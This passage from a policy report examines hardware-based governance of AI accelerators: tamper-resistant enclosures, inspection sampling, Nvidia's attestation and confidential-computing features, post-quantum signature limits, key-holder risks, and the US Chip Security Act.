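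When the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure can delete the device's keys. This stops the attacker from signing false reports, but the accelerator may still compute. To prevent that, the enclosure has to damage the chip permanently, perhaps with a voltage surge. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signed message that all is well, so that someone can investigate if the messages stop.

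Active sensors need power, including while the chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. O'Gara and colleagues would put a battery inside the enclosure and have it trigger the response before it runs out. In an alternative that needs no battery, the enclosure itself serves as the PUF, and the chip derives a key from measurements of the enclosure's walls. If someone drills through a wall, the measurements change and the chip can no longer derive the key. The PUFs in ordinary chips are based on memory cells and don't protect their surroundings this way.

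The PUF enclosure can also stop an attacker from using the accelerator if it encrypts something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. But many accelerators use the same firmware, which brings back the problem of the shared secret. Petrie and Aarne warn that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy, and that copy could unlock every opened chip.

Small devices with this kind of protection already exist. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and level 4 is its highest rating. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with that rating in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about the devices' defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

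It is also unclear how well these methods would work on an accelerator. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, while a single B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A sealed box has to let that heat out, and an attacker could try to get in through any opening for air or coolant.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose an enclosure wrongly detects tampering once in 1,000 years on average. An operator with 100,000 enclosures would lose about 100 accelerators a year, or two a week. If the response only deleted keys, the manufacturer could restore them after an inspection, but attackers would then try to abuse the restoration process. If the response destroyed the chip, the operator would want compensation.

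The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of several accelerators, a whole rack or even a building. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it needn't fit closely around a chip, but one successful attack exposes every chip inside. If a rack holds 72 accelerators and its enclosure costs $360,000 to defeat, the attack costs $5,000 per chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest nesting enclosures, so that the larger one makes it harder to bring equipment near the smaller one. O'Gara and colleagues would also have the layers trigger each other, so that an attacker couldn't study and defeat them one at a time.

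### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Ansari proposes judging the hardware by the standard used for nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material, not to make it impossible. It keeps accounts of the material that states declare, sends inspectors to check the accounts against what is there, and uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images to look for anything undeclared. For chips, the aim would be to ensure that a state that attacked its own hardware left evidence that somebody could find later.

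Parts of this would transfer easily. A chip registry could serve as the accounts, and Petrie and Aarne point out that data centres usually have cameras already. Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on servers or racks. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but an owner would have to break and restore a great many seals without a mistake.

Random sampling makes that difficult. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 sealed accelerators, the owner has tampered with 500, and an inspector examines 60 at random. If every examination reveals any tampering, the chance of missing all 500 is:

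0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

If the seals are poor and reveal tampering only half the time, the chance rises to:

0.975⁶⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%

Even with poor seals, an inspector would therefore catch this owner about four times out of five. But if the owner had tampered with only 50 accelerators, an inspector with perfect seals would miss them all about 74% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the inspector would have to examine about 600 accelerators. Inspections are good at catching the large-scale tampering needed to escape a licensing scheme, but much worse at catching tampering that requires only a few altered chips.

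An owner could also keep the altered chips away from the inspector. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to report them as lost or otherwise unavailable. Whoever runs the registry would have to limit how many chips an owner could report missing before facing an investigation.

Inspectors can start with ordinary visits, which Ansari rates as feasible now, though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. Brundage and colleagues' framework for auditing AI companies, which Ansari cites, has a more demanding top level that includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. They consider that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

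Petrie and Aarne also argue that protection can be imperfect as long as cheating isn't worthwhile. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations less worthwhile without perfect verification. The example is unfortunate, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The IAEA is a better model, but it works inside countries that have agreed to admit inspectors.

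O'Gara and colleagues put less faith in inspection. They accept that visits, cameras and seals can help, but see a clear limit to how thorough an inspection can be, and would prefer hardware that stops tampering in the first place. Nobody would then have to trust everyone with access to the building. Besides keys generated on the chip and layered defences, they recommend:

- testing existing components again with the owner as the attacker, since their designers had other threats in mind;
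- giving the monitoring and enforcement functions to a few small, trusted components, so that there is less to defend;
- using formal verification on the parts that matter most;
- pairing components, so that they refuse to work if someone takes an accelerator apart and combines its pieces with others;
- auditing the hardware regularly against a standard modelled on FIPS 140 but written for AI chips.

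These are mostly proposals for research. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing protections have had little testing on high-performance AI chips, and that testing them may be difficult without the chipmakers' cooperation.

Ansari's standard and theirs suit different owners. A cloud company that wants to keep buying chips has to let inspectors in, so tamper evidence could work there with hardware fairly close to existing products. No inspector will check the seal on a chip that has already reached a smuggler's customer, so only hardware that resists the attack or disables itself would help in that case. Such hardware is still at the research stage for accelerators.

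## Engineering obstacles: silicon, clusters and the installed base

Some of the functions described so far need only new software. Hardware that resists tampering by its owner would take years to design and more years to replace the chips already in use. The table sorts the possible changes by what they require.

| Change | Time | Cost, where known | Chips it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent on the host | Available now | Nvidia charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence | Data-centre GPUs whose owners install the agent |
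| Firmware update | Three months for a prototype and up to a year to deploy, by Petrie's estimate | No public figure | Chips already in use, if the manufacturer signs the update and the owner installs it |
| Added board or enclosure | No firm estimate | No public figure | Chips in buildings that an installer can enter |
| New silicon | One to four years to reach all the leading designs, according to Petrie and Aarne | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors for embedded off-switches | New chips only |

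Nvidia used firmware to extend confidential computing across multiple GPUs after their sale, but fast encryption between GPUs needed new silicon. Confidential computing on the H100 used to protect one GPU at a time. Nvidia says that with firmware version 1.7.0 and a newer driver, eight H100s or H200s and the four switches that connect them can work inside one confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers the switches too. But the GPUs in this mode exchange data unencrypted, because encryption would slow them down. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, Blackwell's NVLink has its own encryption circuits, which work at close to the link's full speed.

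Petrie and Aarne describe ways to add a governance component to a finished server. An installer could put it in a spare drive slot, since each tray of a 72-GPU Nvidia rack has eight and the operator may not use them all. The component could also replace the controller that manages the server. Either method would cover chips already installed, including those in countries that can't buy the newest GPUs. However, an owner may find an added part easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip, and a sophisticated owner might falsify the data before it reaches the part. Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues as saying that strong physical protection "could take several years".

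### The estimates and what has shipped

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to build its proposed security module. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another four years for enough of the chips in use to have the module, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the work had started when CNAS published its estimate, wide deployment would come between mid-2029 and early 2032.

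Nearly three years later, Nvidia sells much of the reporting side of the CNAS design, but no leading accelerator is publicly known to stop working without a regulator's licence. CNAS assumed that the leading firms would work on the problem, so this doesn't show that its estimate was wrong. It expected physical protection to be the hardest part, while Nvidia's published work has mostly been on features that cloud customers want, such as encrypted links. If serious work on physical protection began at the end of 2026, the same estimate would put wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

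Ansari's more detailed ratings, from April 2026, place 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need more engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear way to build them. Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

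Most of the mechanisms he rates as currently deployable don't involve changing the chip. They include physical inspections, export controls, cloud companies' billing records and measurements of a data centre's power use. The table compares his ratings of the chip-based mechanisms with what was on sale by early December 2026.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
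| Location checks in software | Near-term | Nvidia offers one, but hasn't explained how well it resists cheating |
| Attestation built on commercial products | Near-term | On sale, with daily checks in Fleet Intelligence |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D | No product known |
| Proof of what an AI workload did | Requires R&D | Protection now covers whole racks, but standard reports don't describe the workload |
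| Secure metering and off-switches on the chip | Requires R&D | Published designs only |
| Limits on communication built into the chip | Speculative | Encrypted links exist, but without a cap on cluster size |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype known |

The first two ratings already look cautious, while the others still look accurate. This is partly because Ansari rated each mechanism from published literature and chose the more conservative view where sources disagreed, so the ratings lag behind products in fast-moving areas. The mechanisms that have advanced are also the ones customers pay for. For example, a cloud company can sell attestation to a hospital, but customers don't buy chips for a regulator's ability to switch them off.

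### The chips already in use

New chips that carry a mechanism join a stock of old chips that don't. Suppose the world's AI chips provide 100 units of computing capacity today, and every chip sold from now on carries the mechanism. If total capacity doubles each year and nobody scraps an old chip:

After two years: 400 units in total, of which 300 are new, so the mechanism covers 75%.

After four years: 1,600 units in total, of which 1,500 are new, so it covers about 94%.

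If capacity grows by a factor g each year, the share covered after t years is:

share = 1 − 1/gᵗ

| Yearly growth in capacity | Covered after two years | Covered after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 41% | 65% |
| 2 times | 75% | 94% |
| 3 times | 89% | 99% |

Fast growth therefore helps a new mechanism spread. Nvidia can also build new hardware quickly once the design is ready. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, Nvidia's Ian Buck said the company was producing more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is more than 72,000 GPUs a month.

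These figures are shares of capacity. The share of chips with the mechanism would be lower, because each new chip provides more capacity than an old one. Suppose an old chip provides one unit and a new chip provides four. After two years, the 300 new units come from 75 chips and the other 100 units come from 100 old chips, so the mechanism covers 75% of the capacity but only 43% of the chips (75 of 175).

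The old chips can also still do as much computing as before, even as their percentage of the total falls. In the example they provide 100 units throughout, so they can train any model that the whole world's chips could train at the start. A delay increases the uncovered capacity. If the new silicon takes three years to design, total capacity will have reached 800 units before the first chip with the mechanism goes on sale. Two years later the mechanism covers 75% as before, but the uncovered chips provide eight times today's total. Installing a weaker firmware version on half of those chips in the meantime would cut the uncovered capacity to 400 units.

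Petrie and Aarne instead ask whether old chips are still useful at the frontier. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a generation of chips drops out of frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor goes on sale, or later if growth slows. The old chips still work, though, so their owners may sell them, and a buyer who wants to avoid the mechanism has a reason to pay more than others would.

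### From one GPU to a cluster

Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs, so a regulator may want evidence about the whole group. Nvidia's release notes from 2025 describe a confidential computing mode for several Hopper GPUs, though the links between them are unencrypted. Ansari, citing an earlier study by Petrie and colleagues, wrote that confidential computing did not yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, but this was already out of date when he published it.

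Blackwell chips had the circuits to encrypt links between GPUs from the start, but customers couldn't use them across eight GPUs until the driver supported it. When one forum user tried to run eight B200s in a confidential virtual machine, NVLink didn't appear, and the user was told that a later driver would add support. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with the 590 driver.

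| Generation | Largest group that Nvidia says it can protect | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

Nvidia also builds Blackwell GPUs into 72-GPU racks with its Grace CPU. The company lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace but supported on its successor, Vera. Grace racks therefore lack confidential computing on the CPU side, although their GPUs may still be able to sign reports about their own firmware.

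Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin rack as one security domain that includes the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every internal connection. Amazon and Google Cloud were using Vera Rubin systems in production by late 2026, according to Buck. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. These accounts show that customers can buy rack-wide protection, but not how many racks run with it switched on or how it has held up against independent attackers.

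Until recently, customers who wanted confidential computing generally had to work inside a virtual machine. In October 2026, Nvidia introduced a version for dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, where the customer's software runs directly on the hardware, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Large training runs often use such servers, so this change may matter more for governance than another improvement to virtual machines would.

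A frontier cluster of 10,000 Rubin GPUs fills 139 racks. A full check involves about 15,000 reports, one from each GPU and CPU, not counting the switches and network cards, which can also have their own firmware. Intel's attestation service accepts eight GPUs in one request, so the GPUs alone would need 1,250 requests. A computer can easily handle that many, but the cluster's managers also need software to link the results and confirm that every report is fresh, that the GPUs in the reports are the ones doing the job, and that no unchecked machine has joined the network.

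Traffic between racks also leaves the protected domain, so the racks have to encrypt it separately. Tech Edition reports that Nvidia's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. Nvidia gives each Rubin GPU 1,600 gigabits a second of network bandwidth, so it is unclear whether a training cluster could encrypt everything it sends at full speed. Larger racks would keep more of the traffic inside the protected domain. The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026) describes plans to connect 576 and later 1,152 GPUs over NVLink, though Nvidia would have to extend the protection to these larger systems.

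### What the protection costs

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports how much confidential computing slows a Blackwell server. Nvidia ran one openly available model, Qwen 3.5, with confidential computing on and then off, in 14 comparisons that used short and long prompts and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but the 14 results average about 96%.

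At that average, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would need roughly 400 more to do the same work. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would regard a cost increase of 1–2% as a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if a regulation requires it. The average loss falls between these thresholds, so most operators would probably tolerate it under a legal requirement but might not choose it otherwise.

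The loss may be larger elsewhere. The test covered a model answering requests on one server, not training or a rack of servers. The comparison also left out symmetric memory, an optional setting in SGLang, the program that served the model. That setting can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so an operator who normally uses it and can't in confidential mode will see a greater loss. Nvidia's engineers also had to adapt SGLang because confidential mode made the GPU wait for copying that would normally happen in the background. Operators with less carefully tuned software may lose more.

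A regulator could avoid most of this performance loss by requiring attestation only of a GPU's identity and firmware version. The loss comes from encrypting data and from the extra steps needed to send work to the GPU, and such a rule wouldn't need encrypted workloads. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and then adds no delay to individual requests. Fleet Intelligence already attests GPUs that have confidential mode switched off.

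### Repairs, false alarms and offline sites

If 5% of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU cluster fail each year, technicians will replace more than one a day. In a Vera Rubin rack, the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs sit in 18 trays, so replacing a whole tray changes the identities of four GPUs and two CPUs. The replacements have to pass attestation and agree on new encryption keys before the interrupted job can resume. An operator would want to automate this, but an attacker could exploit the automated process to introduce an unapproved machine.

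Firmware versions can complicate hardware replacement. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which combinations of GPU, firmware and driver support each confidential mode. It also warns that Hopper-generation servers can't be downgraded from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. An operator that has validated its software only on 1.7.1 and receives a spare with 1.8.0 has to validate the new version or find another spare.

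A second-hand GPU raises the same problem. A licensing scheme would add another, because a licence tied to the chip would pass to the buyer with any allowance the seller hadn't used. The authority would have to keep allowances small or require the chip to attest before the sale that it had none left.

False alarms become routine in a large fleet. Suppose an operator checks 100,000 GPUs every day, and one healthy GPU in 10,000 fails the check for an innocent reason, such as a lost connection. That makes ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. If the failures are independent, repeating each failed check would cut this to about one false alarm every 1,000 days across the whole fleet. Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence gives no failure rate, so outsiders cannot judge how realistic the assumed rate is.

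GPUs share firmware and certificates, so many faults aren't independent. Nvidia warns of a bug in firmware 1.6.0 that might make a GPU disappear from its host when a server starts in the eight-GPU mode. To a regulator, that looks the same as a removed GPU. A sensible rule would treat a sudden failure of thousands of GPUs on the same version as a probable fault, and reserve inspections for failures that persist in particular machines.

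The rule also has to state what a cluster may do when some GPUs fail their checks. If 10,000 GPUs each pass 99.99% of the time, all of them pass only about 37% of the time. A rule that required every GPU to pass before each training run would block most runs by honest operators. It would be better to exclude the GPUs that failed and let the others start.

Some sites have no internet connection. CRN's *HPE Unveils Vera Rubin Systems, Expands Private Cloud AI Portfolio* (2026) reports that the server maker HPE sells an AI system designed for such sites and aimed at governments and regulated companies. Fleet Intelligence relies on Nvidia's online service, so it can't attest GPUs there. The site would need its own verifier, and someone would have to carry in the expected values and the list of revoked certificates. If the list is a month old, the verifier will accept a certificate that the manufacturer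 revoked last week. The regulator would also need a reason to trust a verifier that sits in the owner's building.

Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their design goals, because licences and update deadlines depend on it. Precision is easy to achieve, since a quartz clock with a typical error of 20 parts per million drifts by less than an hour in five years. But a chip can't take the time from its host, because the owner could set the host's clock back, and the chip's own clock stops when the power goes off unless it has a battery. After six months in a warehouse, a chip may start up with its clock six months behind. It could request a signed time from an outside server, with a nonce in the request, but it would also have to reject slow answers. An offline site would need a trusted source of time inside the building.

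### More than one manufacturer

A rule for all AI accelerators has to work for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. The IETF's vocabulary gives these companies common terms, but each can still have its own certificates, report formats and expected values. A regulator could specify the facts that a report must establish, such as the chip's identity, its firmware version and whether debug access is closed, and let each manufacturer decide how to establish them. The regulator would then have to judge whether designs with different weaknesses are equally secure.

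Coverage in the worked example is lower if some manufacturers don't take part. If companies that supply 70% of new capacity adopt the mechanism and capacity doubles each year, coverage reaches 53% after two years and 66% after four, and it can never exceed 70%. Buyers who dislike the mechanism could also switch to manufacturers that don't use it, so the participating companies might lose market share and coverage might fall.

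One job may also run on hardware from two companies. MarketBeat reports a partnership in which Nvidia's GPUs handle the first part of answering a request and chips from Cerebras, another accelerator company, handle other parts. An attestation report from the GPUs alone would not cover the firmware on the Cerebras chips. Petrie and Aarne want their governance hardware to work with several kinds of accelerator, which favours a separate component over circuits spread through one company's chip. Outsiders can also audit a separate component more easily, although the accelerator's owner can remove it more easily too.

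### Signatures that can't be updated

A large enough quantum computer could break the signatures most widely used today by calculating a private key from the matching public key. Nobody has built one, but anyone who had one could do the same damage as someone who stole the keys that sign firmware, certify chips or issue licences.

A chip can't switch completely to a quantum-resistant scheme through a software update, as a website can, if the code that makes the first signature check is in read-only memory. Even if the manufacturer releases firmware that uses the new scheme for everything it controls, the boot code still checks that firmware with the old scheme. An attacker who can forge an old signature can therefore load different firmware before the new protection starts. Ansari cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, for the general point that replacing obsolete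 cryptography built into hardware means replacing the hardware.

Device identity is easier to preserve. Quantum computers threaten hash functions and long random secrets much less than they threaten these signatures, so the secret in the fuses should remain safe. New firmware could derive a quantum-resistant key from that secret, or from a value that the boot code computes from it, and sign the new public key with the old private key. The manufacturer could then certify the new key. The changeover has to happen while the old signature is still trustworthy, because after that a forger could enrol a false key in the same way. A chip that was switched off or hidden during that period would not get a certified new key.

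Quantum-resistant signatures are also longer. If Petrie's off-switches used signatures as long as Caliptra's, a round of licences for 100,000 chips would grow from 64 gigabytes to about 4.6 terabytes. His compact security blocks assume a conventional signature scheme, so they would also need a new design.

Chipmakers therefore have to decide early whether to support post-quantum signatures. A chip designed in 2027 might go on sale in 2029 and still be working in 2035. If its boot code can check only conventional signatures, no later update will fix that. Caliptra already supports both kinds, but chipmakers can adopt it only in chips that haven't yet gone into production.

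## Who holds the keys: backdoors, sovereignty and the law

A chip's boot code determines whose signatures the chip will accept for the rest of its working life. Nvidia certifies its own GPUs, signs their firmware, publishes the values a verifier should expect and runs the main verification service. No government yet issues operating licences for accelerators, but one that did would also decide whether the chips run.

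### What each key holder could do

A key holder can fail in three ways. A government may force it to follow an order, perhaps one it isn't allowed to disclose. An intruder may use its keys without its knowledge. Or it may be dishonest and act for its own gain. The chip can't distinguish these cases, because the signature is equally valid in each.

| Job | Harm to a regulator | Harm to an owner | Who might notice |
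|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying chips | Certify software that imitates a chip | Revoke a good chip's certificate | An auditor with the production records, or the owner |
| Signing firmware | Release firmware that reports falsely | Add a function that spies on the owner or stops the chip | Someone who can read the source code and rebuild it |
| Verifying reports | Pass chips that should fail | Fail chips that should pass | A second verifier with the same evidence |
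| Issuing licences | License smuggled chips | Refuse to renew a licence | The owner would notice a refusal, but an improper licence might escape everyone |

The firmware-signing key gives its holder the most power, because new firmware can remove a licence check or add one. Even if a manufacturer truthfully says that its chips have no off-switch, a later firmware update could add one.

Abuse is harder to detect when the company that supplies the firmware also publishes the values used to check it. If a government secretly ordered Nvidia to alter its firmware, the altered version would still match Nvidia's expected values. If a laboratory in another country compiled its own list, the government would have to compel that laboratory too.

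Regulators and foreign owners also worry about different failures. An American official might suspect Nvidia of approving doubtful customers because it profits from selling chips, while the operator of a Malaysian data centre might fear that Washington could order Nvidia to reject honest ones. If the US government ran the verifier instead of Nvidia, that would address the official's worry but make the operator's worse.

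### Three things people call a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device by bypassing the protections its owner relies on. Critics of chip tracking often use the word more broadly to mean any access a government requires. The two meanings lead to different conclusions about the proposals.

An open-source reporting agent such as Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor, because the customer knowingly installs it, can read the code and can remove it. It may still collect more data than the customer would like, and a bug could let an intruder in, but the same is true of any monitoring software.

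A mandatory location check amounts to compulsory reporting, because the owner can't refuse it without breaking the rule. It isn't hidden if the law and the product's documentation describe it, and it doesn't let anyone read the owner's data or stop the chip. But if the check runs in closed firmware, the owner also has to trust the manufacturer's assurance that the firmware does nothing else.

A secret off-switch is a backdoor under either meaning, however good the reasons for it. Announcing the switch would remove the secrecy but leave a foreign government in control of the owner's equipment. An operating licence also gives a foreign government this control openly, even if it isn't a backdoor in the strict sense.

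In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

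Nvidia denied the accusation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in off-switch would benefit hackers and damage trust in American technology. His main example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He rejected the comparison with phone features that find or erase a lost device, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

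Reber's argument is strong against off-switches. Thousands of companies may depend on GPUs that trust the same key, and whoever stole that key could stop all of those GPUs. The argument applies much less to a location check, since an intruder who took over a landmark still couldn't stop a chip. A location check does add a program that answers requests from the network and a database showing where valuable chips are, and both need protection. Reber's point about choice is harder to answer, because a buyer can't decline a check that is a condition of sale the way a phone owner can decline a feature.

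Attestation could not have settled the dispute over the H20, because the Chinese regulator suspected Nvidia's own firmware and hardware. To rule out a backdoor, Chinese engineers would have needed the source code, a way to rebuild it and chips to take apart, and they might still have missed a well-hidden circuit. Proving that a backdoor existed would have been easier, because it would have taken only one working demonstration.

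### The argument over a mandate

In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported AI chips. They mainly argue that export controls achieve little if nobody can tell where the chips go. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handled the bill, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that chips won't end up with the Chinese military. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies on national security, also endorsed the bill.

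The sponsors also argue that if the government could check where chips are, it might allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, includes this among the bill's aims. The argument may appeal to an honest buyer in Malaysia who now faces a licensing delay because some other buyers were dishonest.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. The association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, also opposed a mandate. The Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on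 Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives expect mandatory tracking to discourage export deals, and that trade groups warn American companies would lose customers to Chinese rivals.

Later events have weakened the claim that tracking can't be built. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that having chips answer a signal was the cheapest of the options in the bill. Two months later, Nvidia announced that foreign cloud providers would have to use its tracking software.

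The word "untested" is fairer, since Nvidia has published no results from tests of its system against owners who try to cheat. The companies' commercial warning is also plausible, but it depends on what buyers can get elsewhere. Customers who need the fastest available GPU may accept a location check, while those who can manage with a slower Chinese chip can buy that instead.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and its competitors want to sell abroad without extra costs or delays. Firms that sell location technology support the bill and could gain a guaranteed market from it. Nvidia now has its own tracking product, Fleet Intelligence, and a mandate that accepted it could suit the company better than one that required an independent system, which smaller rivals could also use. The Center for AI Safety's campaign arm also supports the bill but does not sell chips.

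### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's lead sponsor in the House, proposed adding a detailed version of it to the House defence bill in June (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The wording that Congress finally votes on could differ.

The 2025 draft identifies the covered products by their export classification numbers, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Huizenga's 2026 version exempts all chips inside the United States and any products not designed or marketed for AI data centres. A chip already in a foreign data centre would come under the requirement only if it were re-exported or transferred within that country.

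Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The options include:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular attestations by a company with headquarters in the United States, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
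- a location check in which the chip answers a trusted landmark.

Here, unlike in the rest of this report, "attestation" means a company's formal declaration about its stock, with no signature from the chip. The department could therefore satisfy the law with paperwork and visits alone, or set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could require signed responses from every GPU in Southeast Asia or accept declarations, depending on how strict it chose to be.

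The first requirement could use only techniques that were feasible on the day the law took effect, and the bill would not direct the department to require a location check that needed physical changes to hardware. This favours firmware and software that use the keys already in the chips. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the department's initial report would be due in late July 2027, a proposed rule in late September and the final rule by the end of 2027.

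The 2026 version makes the duty to report diversion optional for the department to impose, but a report would no longer require evidence of diversion. Under the 2025 draft, the department had to make licensed exporters report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. In the 2026 version, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, which would apply whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report without evidence of smuggling. Location checks need a consequence for when a chip fails to respond, and this requirement would provide one if the department chose to include it.

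The department could also keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This would in effect be a chip registry, but the bill doesn't require it to include each chip's public key, which an inspector would need to match a chip to its entry.

The department would study stronger mechanisms within two years, and then once a year for three years, estimating their effect on performance, the risk that they would introduce new vulnerabilities, and the cost of defeating them on a large scale. That last estimate would fill one of the largest gaps in the public evidence. The department could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after finishing a study, so the first might not arrive until the end of 2030. The marked-up 2025 draft shows an earlier list of methods to study, which included checks on workloads and ways to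 alter the function of illegally obtained chips. The 2026 version omits both but keeps a general category for other ways to prevent unauthorised use.

The clause on kill switches provides that nothing in the bill should be taken to "direct" the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function. Its two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The department would have no duty to require a kill switch, but the clause does not prohibit it from doing so, and the department might argue that its other export-control powers allow it. A buyer looking for a guarantee would want the bill to state that the department may not require such a mechanism.

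Another clause would let the department waive the requirements, but only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

### From committee to the defence bill

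Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version in May 2025. That July, the White House called in its AI plan for the government to explore location checks for advanced chips, according to Transformer. In August, supporters drafted an amendment to attach the measure to that year's defence bill, but it did not become law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The congressional record entry reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives this result by "yeas and nays", which means a recorded vote. Huizenga's press release that day, *UNANIMOUS*, gives the same figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), also published that day, reported a voice vote, in which individual members are not counted. The reports may differ because committees sometimes hold a voice vote first and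 a recorded one later in the session.

The bill then needed a vote in each chamber, and its supporters again looked to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version the House passed had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), which described the Senate's language on chip exports as a proposed amendment as of 23 November. But *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) had reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act. Either way, negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a final text.

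Support grew in November, after the Democrats won control of both chambers and Huang briefly resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. On 4 December Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the package. Her sources said the changes to the bills were minimal and expected the package to be released within days. As of early December, both chambers still had to pass it and the president still had to sign it.

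Even if the Act passes, it will help to locate chips but won't stop smuggled ones from working. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced processors. According to Infobae, each processor would have to check its licence before connecting. This gives some support to foreign buyers who suspect that location checks are a first step towards tighter control. The device identity used in those checks can also tie a licence to a specific chip.

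### Rules on renting chips

Location checks don't reveal who rents a chip. Until November 2026, US rules on renting foreign chips to Chinese companies were unsettled, and the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips for large rentals of this kind.

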